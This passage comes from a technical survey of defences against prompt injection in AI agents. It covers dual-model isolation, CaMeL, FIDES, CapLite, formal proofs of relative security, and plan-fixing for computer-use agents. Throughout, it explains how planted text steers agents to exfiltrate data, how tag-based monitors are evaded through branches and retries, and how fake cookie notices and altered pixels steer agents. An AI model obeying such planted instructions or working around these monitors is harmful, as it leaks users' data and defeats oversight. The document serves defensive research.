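4. The controller stores the answer as $VAR2 and tells the planner that the formatting has finished. If the planted instruction is still in the answer, the planner doesn't see it.
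5. The planner writes a call that sends $VAR2 to john.doe@company.com. The controller puts the stored text into the body of the email and sends it. John Doe receives whatever the quarantined model wrote, which could be an accurate schedule, a false meeting time or the planted instruction itself.

The attempt to forward the inbox fails at step 3 no matter how the outsider words it. The wording can affect only the content of the email.

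The protection depends on keeping the contents of both variables away from the planner. Willison warns that a malicious prompt could get one model to pass the injection to the next through its output. His one exception is for answers that pass a format check, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

Some defences called "dual-LLM" break isolation by letting the planner read text that the quarantined model wrote. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes one in which the planner reads the quarantined model's summary. The quarantined model is told not to reproduce anything that looks like a prompt. Whether an injection gets through therefore depends on how that model responds to the injection's wording, so this defence is recognition-based even though it uses two models.

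Even a correct implementation is easy to break. Willison called his own solution "pretty bad", partly because a mistake in a later feature could let untrusted text reach the planner and undo the earlier work.

### A correct call with a corrupted value

In the schedule example, the attacker couldn't redirect the email because the user had supplied the address. Many requests leave the assistant to find such details itself. Willison (2025) discusses a flaw that Google DeepMind researchers found in his design, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name.

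The planner can't read the notes, so it calls the quarantined model to extract the address and then passes the result, by name, to the email tool. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The document then goes to the attacker, even though the planner made the right calls in the right order. Requiring the output to be an email address doesn't help, because the attacker's address is one too.

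The Google DeepMind researchers built CaMeL to address this. It keeps the two models and adds an interpreter, which is software that runs a program one step at a time. The planner writes its plan in a restricted version of the Python programming language. For Bob's document, the plan might look like this:

```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Bob's address", notes)
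title   = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes)
file    = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=file)
```

As the interpreter runs the program, it records which earlier values each new value came from. In this case, it records that the address came from the notes, which someone other than the user may have written. It keeps this information in a capability tag attached to each value, which lists the value's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that takes the tool, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason.

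In Willison's example, the policy allows an email to any address the user already trusts, and the system can ask the user to approve any other. The policy doesn't have to detect anything wrong with the attacker's address. If neither address is on the trusted list, the system treats Bob's real address the same way as the attacker's, since both came from the notes. The user may therefore be asked to approve an honest request too. The schedule email needs no approval if the policy allows addresses that the user typed and sets no condition on the body.

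CaMeL checks each tool call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. This earlier check can enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring a security team's approval before the agent cuts a computer off from the network. The agent has read no tool results at that stage, so text planted in them can't affect the check.

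### Labels for trust and confidentiality

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), takes a similar approach but lets the planner see more. It gives every piece of data two labels. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it.

When the agent combines pieces of data, the result gets the more cautious label of each kind. One untrusted input makes the result untrusted. For confidentiality, only people who may read all of the inputs may read the result, so the new list is the intersection of the old ones:

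{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dev} = {Ben, Cara}

FIDES gives a model's output the combined label of everything in the model's context, because it doesn't try to work out which parts influenced the output.

This rule would severely limit an ordinary agent, since all its decisions would count as untrusted once it had read one outside email. FIDES therefore hides a value behind a variable name if showing it would give the planner's context a more restrictive label. The planner still sees the rest. In a list of bank transactions, for example, it can see the dates and amounts but not the descriptions.

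The labels are reliable only if whoever assigns them correctly judges which data to trust. In one test, the user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner classified a large payment as suspicious and changed the password without opening any of the transaction descriptions. FIDES allowed this because the amounts were labelled as trusted, even though anyone who can send the user money can choose the amount.

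Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that the planner in FIDES, unlike CaMeL's, may open a variable and read its contents, which makes its context untrusted from then on. This helps with tasks in which the next action depends on what the agent finds.

FIDES checks each tool call against a policy before it runs. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, describe two basic rules. The trusted-action rule allows a call if the agent chose it in a trusted context and any arguments the policy singles out, such as the recipient, are also trusted. The permitted-flow rule allows a call that sends data out if every recipient is allowed to read the data. In their version, a tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the rules, while other consequential tools must satisfy the trusted-action rule.

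The table applies this to the schedule assistant, assuming John Doe is allowed to read only some of the calendar entries.

| Call | Planner's context | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send John Doe the schedule, with the entries still hidden | Trusted | Pass | Fail | Allowed |
| Send John Doe the schedule after the planner has read the entries | Untrusted | Fail | Fail | Blocked |
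| Forward the inbox to the outsider after the planner has read the entries | Untrusted | Fail | Fail | Blocked |
| Send John Doe one entry that he may read, by variable name, after the planner has read the entries | Untrusted | Fail | Pass | Allowed |

The last row is a partial exception to isolation. The planner has read the outsider's text by then, so a persuasive instruction could cause it to send an email the user never asked for. The harm is limited because John Doe receives only something he is entitled to see. But the wording may affect whether the planner sends the email, so an attacker could gain something by rewording the instruction. Applying the trusted-action rule to every email would prevent this, though it would also block more of the legitimate requests.

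FIDES also lets the planner get information from untrusted text by restricting the form of the answer. Suppose the user wants the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planner sends the quarantined model a yes-or-no question and reads only the answer. If it is "yes", the planner has the quarantined model extract the details and passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. An instruction planted in an email can cause a false "yes" or falsify the details, but it can't reach the planner.

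Costa and colleagues measure the influence such an answer allows by how much information it can carry. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, and a choice between three tasks carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits. Free text has no such limit. FIDES adds the answer's type to its label, so a policy can allow an action based on an untrusted "yes" but block one based on an untrusted paragraph. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

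Costa and colleagues ran a fixed attack template from AgentDojo against three agents based on GPT-4o, with and without policy checks, and corrected the benchmark's scoring by hand. Without the checks, the attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and 21 times against FIDES, whose planner could open hidden variables and act on what it read. It never succeeded against a stricter version of FIDES whose planner could not open them. With the checks, no attack succeeded against any of the three agents.

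AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on, but Costa and colleagues discounted all three by hand. One reason they give for such corrections is that the policy had permitted the attacker's action, such as sending a Slack message that revealed nothing confidential. They also marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks targeted it, but someone who labels real data won't know in advance where the attacks will be.

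### Who writes the rules?

A monitor can enforce a rule perfectly even when the rule is bad. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested several defences in which the agent's own model writes something that software then enforces. The tests covered 15 open-weight models, most of them small, with 13,935 AgentDojo attacks against each defence.

Progent, a defence, has the model write a policy listing the permitted calls and update it after each call. The attack succeeded against it 676 times. IPIGuard, in which the model draws up a graph of the calls it will need, allowed 435 successes, and DRIFT, which uses a planned sequence of calls and a list of constraints, allowed 214. CaMeL allowed 20. Its model writes the program, but its developers wrote the policies, so the model's mistakes mostly made tasks fail. One model failed to produce a working program in 68% of runs.

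Xu and colleagues conclude that the model shouldn't write its own permissions, so their system, CapLite, derives them from the tool descriptions. It classifies a tool as a "write" if its name or description begins with a verb such as "send" or "pay". The planner receives only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and fixes a list of writes before the agent reads any results. The agent can then look things up freely, but nothing it finds can add a write to the list.

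The monitor also checks the arguments that determine whom or what a write affects, such as a recipient or an amount. Each must exactly match a value in the user's request, unless the user confirms it separately. The schedule email can go out if the user typed John Doe's address, but CapLite has to ask for confirmation if the user wrote only "my boss". Because the monitor compares each value with a set already fixed by the user's request, a persuasive explanation of why the outsider's address is correct makes no difference.

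None of the 13,935 attacks succeeded against CapLite. The 272 attempts with two attacks that Xu and colleagues wrote specifically against its design also failed, though CapLite completed far fewer of its users' tasks than an undefended agent. These were all fixed attacks, and stopping every fixed attack would be weak evidence that a detector works. The argument for CapLite rests on its design, because Xu and colleagues say its guarantee holds whatever instructions the model follows. The tests therefore mainly check that the software works as intended.

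The guarantee covers only writes. Planted text can still influence what the agent looks up, the dates and times in its calls, the body of a message and the final answer to the user. It might also make the agent stop early, because the first call the monitor denies cancels the rest.

Within those limits, an attacker could write a thousand versions of the instruction to forward the inbox, and the monitor would still base its decision on the same request and the same list of committed writes. The claim to be tested is that if a monitor never consults the text, an attacker gains no influence over the choice of actions by rewording it.

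## What has been proved about isolation, and on what assumptions?

Tests alone cannot settle whether rewording ever helps an attacker against isolation, because they cover only the texts that somebody tried. A proof can cover every possible text, but it is about a mathematical model of the agent and applies to a real agent only as far as the agent matches the model.

### What a perfect test score leaves open

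Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, built a banking agent called Randori and ran AgentDojo's nine injections against each of its 16 banking tasks, three times each. In 97 of the 144 pairings, the attack needed a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, so fixing the plan in advance was generally enough to defeat it. In the other 47 pairings, which were a harder test, the agent resisted all 141 attempts with two of the three models tested.

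Even this perfect score supports only a fairly weak conclusion. Repeats of the same pairing are not independent, so the sample size is 47 rather than 141. When an agent resists all n attacks in a sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true resistance rate runs from

n / (n + 1.96²)

to 100%. For n = 47 the lower end is 92.4%, so the result is compatible with about one pairing in 13 being vulnerable.

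A larger test would narrow the interval, but the calculation also assumes that the tested attacks are a random sample of those the agent will face, and attackers don't choose at random. If one wording in a million works, random testing will probably miss it, but attackers who find and copy it will soon use almost nothing else.

### Noninterference

A proof about isolation might establish noninterference, the classical property that Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined in 1982. A system has this property if any two runs that differ only in what is secret from an observer look the same to that observer. For an agent, the secrets are the user's data, and the observer is an attacker who also writes the untrusted content. Noninterference then means that nothing the attacker receives depends on the user's data, whatever the attacker sends.

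The same definition can be applied to trust instead of secrecy. Two runs that differ only in their untrusted text must then produce the same trusted results.

Both versions are too strict for many useful agents. Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's availability. The user wants the sender to learn this, but noninterference rejects the assistant because its reply reveals something about the user's calendar. The usual remedy is a policy that lists what the agent may release. However, somebody has to write one for each task, and it doesn't separate what the task discloses from what an injection adds.

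### Relative security

Dongol's alternative compares the agent with a reference agent, which runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. A leak is a pair of runs in which the user's secrets differ and the attacker sends the same texts but sees different things. The agent is relatively secure if, for every leak it has, the reference agent, starting from the same memory, can also leak the difference between the same two secrets.

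The idea of relative security comes from research on processors, which save time by running instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. The Spectre attacks of 2018 exploited this to extract secrets. A processor is called "relatively secure" if running instructions early leaks nothing that running the program in order wouldn't. Dongol and others published their work on this idea at a peer-reviewed conference in 2024 and in a journal in 2025. The paper that applies it to prompt injection is a preprint.

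When the reference agent reproduces a leak, it may receive a different text from the one the attacker sent. Suppose an outsider's email orders the meeting assistant to send the calendar, and the model obeys. Relative security allows this disclosure, because the outsider could have learned the same thing with a genuine meeting request. If the email also asks for a password-reset code and the model includes it, the agent violates relative security, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

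This comparison can be too lenient. For example, a reference agent might let an outsider guess a secret number and reply "right" or "wrong", while an injection makes the real agent send the whole number. The real agent still satisfies relative security because, for any two secret numbers, some guess would tell them apart, even though one guess reveals far less than the number. Dongol defines a stricter version that rules out this case by fixing the reference agent's input before anyone knows the secret.

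A monitor that denies every call is also relatively secure, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't make any calls either. Developers therefore have to measure separately whether the agent still completes its tasks.

Checking each tool separately also cannot establish that an agent is secure. An agent may be secure with either an inbox or web access alone, but leak data when it has both. Removing a tool can even make a secure agent insecure, if the reference agent was disclosing the same data through that tool.

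### The fence theorem

Dongol's main result starts from a small example in which Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The agent can also fetch web pages, and the email contains an instruction to fetch an address on the attacker's site that ends with the account number. If the model follows it, the attacker's server receives the number. The reference agent never fetches anything, so this "leaky summariser" is not relatively secure.

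The "fenced summariser" has the same plan, but the monitor revokes the web tool when the agent reads the email. If the model still tries to fetch the page, the monitor denies the call and the attacker sees nothing.

The fence theorem generalises this example. If the monitor revokes a set of tools at the first untrusted read and never restores them, the agent is relatively secure for every possible plan, under these conditions:

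- Injected instructions call only tools in the revoked set.
- Each injected instruction is a single call. It isn't a program that can also change the plan's stored values.
- The model obeys at moments fixed in advance, which don't depend on the secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's outgoing calls, but not their timing.

For an agent that runs indefinitely, another condition is that the model eventually stops obeying injections and returns to its plan.

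The proof compares the two agents step by step. Whenever the real agent attempts an injected call, the monitor denies it without any visible effect, and the reference agent waits. At all other steps, the two agents do the same thing. The attacker therefore receives identical messages from both. This is more than relative security requires, and it also satisfies the stricter version.

Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole theory of about 31,600 lines. The AI coding tool Claude Code helped generate the proofs, but Isabelle rejects invalid proofs whoever wrote them. It doesn't check whether the definitions describe real agents well, so mistakes are more likely to remain there.

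### Why rewording doesn't help

The theorem bears on selection because of how it represents the language model. Dongol represents it as a parser, a function that takes any piece of untrusted text and returns either nothing or a tool call. The call's arguments may draw on everything in the agent's memory, including secrets. One parser might return a tool call only for blunt orders, another only for polite requests, and another for every text that contains the letter "e".

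The theorem holds for all of these parsers, as long as the calls they return are to revoked tools. Rewording an injection changes what goes into the parser, but the theorem covers every possible output. No wording can extract a secret through a revoked tool, so every wording has zero fitness for that goal.

The result is different for spotlighting, the hardened prompt that marks untrusted text, in the same framework. If some model would obey a text without the marks, another possible model would obey the marked version in the same way. The summariser therefore leaks under any marking scheme, unless we assume that the model does not obey marked text. Dongol similarly treats training as an assumption about the parser.

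A proof rules out any gain from rewording an attack only if it covers all attacks of a given kind. In another of Dongol's cases, the monitor lets the agent fetch only the address of a newsletter. The agent is secure against an injected instruction to fetch the attacker's address with a secret attached, and against one to fetch the newsletter. But an attacker could inject an instruction to fetch the newsletter if the secret is 0 and the attacker's address otherwise. The monitor allows only the newsletter call, so an attacker who can tell whether the call went out learns whether the secret is 0.

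### Where to put the fence

The timing of the fence is critical. Dongol compares three plans that withdraw the agent's sending tool at different points.

| Case | When the plan withdraws the tool | What an injected call can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Late fence | After reading the email and then a secret | The secret |
| Middle fence | After reading the email but before the secret | Private data already in memory |
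| Early fence | Before reading the email | Nothing |

The middle fence may not be safe, even though the agent loses the tool before it reads the secret. Agents often keep data from earlier sessions, and the model can follow the email's instructions as soon as it has read them.

An agent that handles one request after another eventually needs its tools back. If the monitor restores them while an old email is still in the model's context, an instruction in that email can take effect. The monitor can restore them safely when a new session begins, provided the new session clears everything the model kept from the old one.

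The schedule assistant has to send an email after it reads the calendar. One of Dongol's examples suggests a partial solution, which is to give the assistant a separate sending tool for each recipient. The monitor could then revoke all of these tools except the one for John Doe. The theorem would cover injections that call any revoked tool, including an attempt to forward the inbox to the outsider, but not an injection that sends private material to John Doe.

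### Approving a tool or approving a call

An approval lets the agent use a tool after reading untrusted content. Suppose Alice's agent reads an email, she approves a reply, and the agent sends it. The agent also has private data in memory, but the plan never has the agent send it.

If Alice's approval merely permits the next use of the sending tool, an injection in the email can use that approval before she does. After Alice approves her reply but before the agent sends it, the model follows the injected instructions and sends her private data to the attacker. The monitor then blocks her reply because the approval has already been used.

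If Alice approves the exact message instead, the monitor allows an injected call only when it is identical to her reply. Dongol proves that the agent then sends every approved reply and nothing else, for any injection that uses the sending tool, assuming the model doesn't obey injections forever. (Whether Alice approves wisely is a separate matter.)

A leak remains if the attacker can measure timing. When the injected message matches the approved one, the reply goes out one step early. The attacker can then tell whether Alice's private data is the same as her reply, which usually reveals very little.

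### Tags that follow data but not branches

Dual-model designs have a different weakness, because the quarantined model's answers can still affect the plan. Dongol models a plan with tags like CaMeL's. The plan asks the quarantined model a question about the user's private notes and an outsider's email. A monitor blocks any value tagged as private from being sent to the outsider. The answer depends on the notes, so it is tagged as private and always blocked. This is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but it also blocks honest replies.

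Suppose that, instead of sending the answer, the plan sends 1 if the answer is 1 and 0 otherwise. The monitor allows this because both numbers are constants in the program and carry no private tag. An injected instruction can make the quarantined model answer 1 exactly when the notes contain a 1. The outsider then learns this from the number that arrives, because the tags follow the data but don't record which branch the program took.

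CaMeL has a strict mode that is meant to close this gap by also tagging values with the conditions they depend on, but Dongol did not model that mode.

Garby and colleagues show that following conditions isn't enough if the system looks only at branches the program actually takes. CaMeL would block a program that emails an outsider directly when an account balance exceeds a threshold. The following program, based on a classic example from the 1970s, gets round the check:

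```
tmp  = True
rich = True
if account.balance > threshold:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email(outsider, "rich!")
```

If the balance is high, the program sets `tmp` to false, and CaMeL marks `tmp` as secret. The program then skips the second branch, so `rich` stays true and public, and the program sends the email. If the balance is low, the program doesn't change `tmp`, so `tmp` stays public. The second branch then sets `rich` to false, and the program sends no email. CaMeL treats `rich` as public in both runs, although its value reveals whether the balance is high.

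Garby and colleagues found other gaps at the edges of the tracking:

- **Retries.** When a plan fails, ordinary software outside the interpreter asks for a new one, and each attempt starts without the old tags. Whether a policy blocked the last attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.
- **Text formatting.** Inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text written in the program makes the result count as trusted.

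These gaps probably differ in practical importance. CaMeL's planner writes its program before it reads any untrusted content, so an outsider can't directly dictate the program about the balance, and an honest planner would rarely need to write it. The formatting error looks easier to trigger by accident, since programs often insert values into text. In the earlier example of sending a document to Bob, inserting his address into text would presumably remove the tag that the policy relies on.

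The CaMeL paper passed peer review and appeared at a 2026 conference on secure machine learning. CaMeL's designers argued from its design that it is secure, but they did not prove it, and they described a formal treatment as an important next step.

### A proof for programs that a model writes

Garby and colleagues respond with LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Every value carries a label for secrecy and trust, which the interpreter updates at every step. Programs can also start, copy and clear conversations with a model, so a programmer can build the split between planner and quarantined model when a task needs it, instead of having it fixed in the system.

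The LLMbda paper proves a form of noninterference for every program in its language, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. The theorem makes no assumption about what code the interpreter might extract from a model's output, so it still applies when an attacker manipulates the model into writing a strange program. Microsoft's FIDES also has a noninterference theorem, but only for one particular agent loop, and its secrecy guarantee doesn't cover information that escapes through the choice of branch.

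The theorem has to allow for chance, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It also allows a program to reveal something by failing to finish. Take two inputs that differ only in what an observer shouldn't see, and suppose the program fails to finish with probability d₁ on one and d₂ on the other. The distance between the two sets of outcomes the observer might see (half the sum of the differences in probability) is at most

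(d₁ + d₂) / 2

With failure rates of 2% and 4%, the distance is at most 3 percentage points. If the program always finishes, the observer sees the same outcomes with the same probabilities and so learns nothing.

This allowance is important for closing the gap with branches. LLMbda stops a run if the program tries to add to a public conversation from a branch that depends on a secret. The stop may itself reveal one bit. But LLMbda agents retry inside the language, so the labels carry over and an attacker can't collect a new bit from each attempt. Randori practises on invented data until its plan works, and only then runs the plan on the real account.

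Some tasks need untrusted information to affect a trusted action. An agent might sort an incoming email into one of a few fixed categories and use the category as the subject of its reply. LLMbda's `endorse` command relabels such a value as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that endorsing a value can't leak secrets. But the guarantee of trust no longer applies to that value, so a plan that endorses too freely can undo much of the protection.

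In their tests, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori across the three models succeeded, and both were repeats of the same attack. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker had replaced the file with a fraudulent payment request. The agent endorsed the request and paid it. Without the `endorse` command the attack failed, but the agent also couldn't pay a genuine bill from a file.

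A program called Lean checked the proofs, which apply to the same interpreter that ran these tests. This removes a common source of error, a mismatch between a proof and the software people use. The developer still has to label each source correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. The proofs also use a simple model of the outside world that treats all tools and data sources as part of the program. The paper lists no journal or conference, so it is best treated as a preprint.

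### Checking a plan before it runs

A theorem about an interpreter doesn't show that a particular plan is good. CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, checks plans in advance. It turns each plan into a diagram of states, one for each point in the program. Each state records which tool runs at that point, which tools have already run, and which arguments came from untrusted sources. Software called a model checker then examines every path through the diagram.

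Rules for the model checker use a logic that can refer to time. For example:

AG(call_update_password ⇒ password_trusted)

Here "AG" means "at every point on every path", so the rule requires any new password to come from a trusted source. Rules can also require something to happen eventually, such as an agent resolving or escalating every ticket it opens. CaMeL can't naturally enforce this kind of rule when it checks calls one at a time, because a plan that omits this step contains no forbidden call.

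Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven rules of this general kind and, for each rule, a faulty plan that breaks it. CaMeLoT caught all seven faulty plans, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose the rules to go beyond what CaMeL can express, so the comparison shows a difference in scope rather than reliability.

Some facts, such as who can read a shared file, are unknown until the agent runs, and CaMeLoT leaves these to CaMeL. CaMeLoT could express 22 of the 28 CaMeL policies for AgentDojo's consequential tools. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, with no attacks. In 22 of these tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. The systems agreed on whether to allow the plan in 59 of the other 75. In the remaining 16, CaMeLoT alone allowed the plan nine times and CaMeL alone seven times.

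CaMeLoT treats a value as untrusted whenever its trustworthiness can't be determined in advance, so it will block some safe plans. It also assumes that any branch could go either way and that a loop could run any number of times. This work, too, is best treated as a preprint.

### What has to be true of the real system

Dongol lists seven assumptions that a real system must satisfy for the theorems to apply.

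| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Ordinary software runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change its steps | The model makes the planned calls itself |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and untrusted read goes through the monitor | The agent has a browser that the monitor doesn't control |
| Mediated reads | Outside text reaches the model only after the monitor allows the read | The system loads an outsider's tool descriptions before the monitor starts |
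| Silent denials | The attacker can't see that the monitor refused a call | An error message or public log shows the refusal |
| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the agent's internal steps | Displaying an answer loads an image from the attacker's server |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content | Long-term memory carries a planted instruction over |
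| Trusted channels | Outsiders can't write to the sources that the agent trusts | The agent trusts a calendar that accepts outsiders' invitations |

A 2024 attack on ChatGPT called SpAIware exploited a failure of the fresh-session assumption. A web page or document made the chatbot save an instruction to its long-term memory. In later conversations, that instruction made it display an image whose address contained the user's messages, and loading the image sent them to the attacker. A fence that closes when the agent reads a web page, but not when it loads memory, doesn't stop this. Dongol shows that treating the memory as untrusted content restores the guarantee.

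Visible refusals can also leak private information when every forbidden call fails. Suppose a private setting determines whether the agent may use an internal tool, and an injection makes the model try it. An attacker who can see the refusal learns the setting, even though the agent sent nothing.

Even a system that satisfies all seven assumptions is protected only against leaks. Relative security does not cover an injection that deletes the user's calendar without revealing anything. It also does not cover systems of several agents, or side channels such as clues in network traffic. Planner errors are excluded too, because the reference agent runs the same plan. If a mistaken plan sends a secret to the attacker, the reference agent sends it too, so the leak does not violate relative security.

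Dongol also leaves out tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine run by the attacker, and models that look at a secret before deciding whether to obey. The fence would still deny these models' calls to revoked tools, so the result may well extend to such models, but nobody has proved this.

The exclusion of agents with no fixed plan probably affects the most existing software. An ordinary agent chooses each call after reading the result of the last one, so a reference agent has no plan to follow, and relative security is not defined for the ordinary agent.

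## What can injected text still change when the plan is fixed?

When an agent's plan is fixed, an outsider's text can't add an action to it, but the planned actions may still use values that come from that text. In the schedule example, the outsider can try to influence the wording of the email to John Doe, the values the quarantined model extracts from the calendar, the branch the plan takes, and the request the user approves.

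Attacks through these remaining channels succeed by supplying a believable answer to a query already in the plan, whereas attacks on a filter succeed by looking harmless.

### The content of a permitted message

The outsider can falsify the schedule without giving any instruction, simply by sending an invitation with a false time. If a model formats the entries, a planted instruction might also make it drop a meeting or add a paragraph in the user's voice.

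Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an email that asks a coworker to approve a security-sensitive action or ignore an alert. It goes to a legitimate recipient from the user's own account, so a rule restricting recipients doesn't stop it. For this reason, they warn against treating messages inside an organisation as safe.

The message can also leak data if the attacker is the recipient. Suppose the outsider asks for a meeting and the user tells the assistant to reply. The quarantined model drafts the reply from the outsider's email and the user's private notes. In Dongol's version, without capability tags, an injection makes the model quote the notes in the reply, and the assistant sends it as planned. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues add that an attacker could have the data encoded in invisible characters, so a user who read the draft would see nothing wrong.

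The attacker's text may still have to influence the quarantined model's output. After that, its success depends on the reader, John Doe, who is more likely to act on text that resembles an ordinary schedule or a routine request than on a strange command.

### The value that the quarantined model returns

Suppose the user also wants a taxi to the first meeting of the day. Under the plan, the quarantined model returns a time and an address, which both go to a booking tool. As with Bob's address, a format check doesn't test whether a value is true, so it would accept 7:30 when the meeting starts at 9:00. An attack is therefore most likely to succeed if it supplies a false but plausible answer.

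### The branch that the plan takes

A user might say, "If I have a meeting after five, tell John I can't come to dinner. Otherwise, send him my schedule." The planner writes both emails into the plan, and the quarantined model answers yes or no to whether there is a meeting after five. An outsider who sends an invitation for 5:30 can trigger the email cancelling dinner, and so choose between two branches that the user authorised.

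The schedule assistant needs few branches like this, but an agent that operates a computer screen needs many more because the screen's contents can't be predicted.

### Planning every branch for a computer screen

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. It normally chooses each action after looking at the screen, so injected text on any screen can change the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to this kind of agent, with a planner that writes the entire program before any model sees the screen.

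The program has to cover situations that might arise, such as a browser already being open or a website displaying a cookie notice. At each stage, a quarantined vision model describes the screen. Another quarantined call compares the description with a prediction in the plan, such as that a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter then takes the branch the planner wrote for that result. If the branch includes a click, the vision model supplies the coordinates.

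These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five and four in CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo. Roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that didn't run. The extra structure was necessary, since the full version completed 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts and a simpler version completed only 11.

The design guarantees that the planner alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions, so a web page can't add an action, however persuasive its text is. The guarantee doesn't cover the vision model's answers. Foerster and colleagues also left out CaMeL's policies on arguments, because a click at the same coordinates could close a window or delete a file.

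They tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary desktop programs. They report that it keeps up to 57% of the performance of frontier models and improves the performance of smaller open models by up to 19%. Both figures depend on giving the isolated agent several attempts.

Without isolation, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 of the automatically scored tasks in one attempt each. The isolated agent completed 31 of those 109 (28%) with one attempt and 62 (57%) with five. The five-attempt figure counts a task as done if any attempt works, so in practice someone would have to recognise the successful attempt. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out any tasks that only the isolated agent could do.

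The 19% gain is for UI-TARS, a small open model trained to operate screens. Its score rose from 24.4% alone to 29.0% in the isolated design, but the higher score allowed three attempts and the lower one allowed only one. Both scores include 30 tasks that OSWorld can't check automatically and counts as successes. With a single attempt, the isolated agent completed 51 of the other tasks, which gives

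(51 + 30) / 369 ≈ 22%

This is slightly worse than UI-TARS alone, but the results show that an agent can do a fair amount of screen work from a plan it wrote without seeing the screen. The choice of planner mattered most. In a test of nine planner models on 17 tasks, the best completed 12 and the weakest completed four.

### Branch steering

Foerster and colleagues call the remaining weakness branch steering. Misleading content on a page leads the agent to take a branch that the plan permits but that serves the attacker.

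Most browsing plans include a step that finds and dismisses cookie notices. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like one. If the vision model mistakes the advertisement for a real notice, the agent clicks it and arrives at the attacker's website, even though every action it took was in the plan. The attacker doesn't need to see the plan, because that step is so predictable.

Another attack made small changes to the pixels of an advertisement on a medicines website. The user wanted to browse natural products, but the altered image led the vision model to wrongly select a particular drug and give a plausible reason, that the drug was categorised as a natural product.

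The cookie attack worked every time against plans that handled notices in the typical way. Foerster and colleagues then added two redundant checks. One compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying structure, and the other also had a second vision model examine the screenshot. The table gives the results, but the detection rates are not directly comparable because each check faced a different version of the attack.

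| Redundant check | Attacks detected | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Page structure | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| Page structure and second vision model | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

These samples are so small that five detections in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%. The false alarms are still informative, because nearly all were genuine cookie notices. A check strict enough to catch more fakes would probably block more real notices too. The pixel attack got past even the strictest setting, and the fuller check raised token use from 1.9 to 6.6 times that of an undefended agent.

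### Limiting what each branch may do

In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) propose COBRA, a system that puts limits on each branch before the agent sees any untrusted content.

1. The planner writes a branching program from the user's request and from descriptions of websites and tools that the user has approved. If the task needs a critical value that neither the user nor an authorised source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it at this stage.
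2. Ordinary software identifies the branches. The planner then attaches limits to each one, such as the websites it may contact and the values it may send.
3. The program runs, and the vision model answers its questions in a fixed format, such as a price or a date. Software checks each answer against the limits for the current branch.
4. Other software checks the web request or tool call that results from the agent's action. If the branch permits a price of $40, a request that contains $80 fails.

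The last step avoids the problem that clicks have no fixed meaning, because a web request usually shows what the click did. Permissions also expire when the program leaves a branch.

Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark, STEER-Bench, with 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. None of the attacks succeeded against COBRA. The researchers could run 74 of the cases on other agents. These attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% of the time against the earlier design by Foerster and colleagues, so a fixed plan alone gave very little protection against them. COBRA kept 97% of the earlier design's performance on harmless tasks and wrongly blocked four of 138 harmless runs.

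The perfect score mainly shows that the software enforces its limits. STEER-Bench counts an attack as successful when a harmful action violates the limits in force at the time, so an attack that stayed within a badly chosen limit might not count.

In tests on WASP, an outside benchmark, COBRA could restrict only which websites the agent contacted when it had no description of what each site can do. It blocked the five attacks that went to another site, but all 14 that misused the permitted site succeeded. In one case, the user wanted to comment on a software issue, and the injection tried to register an access key on the same site. With site descriptions, COBRA blocked all 19 attacks. Two further attacks changed only the meaning of free text in a permitted request, and COBRA has no rule for that.

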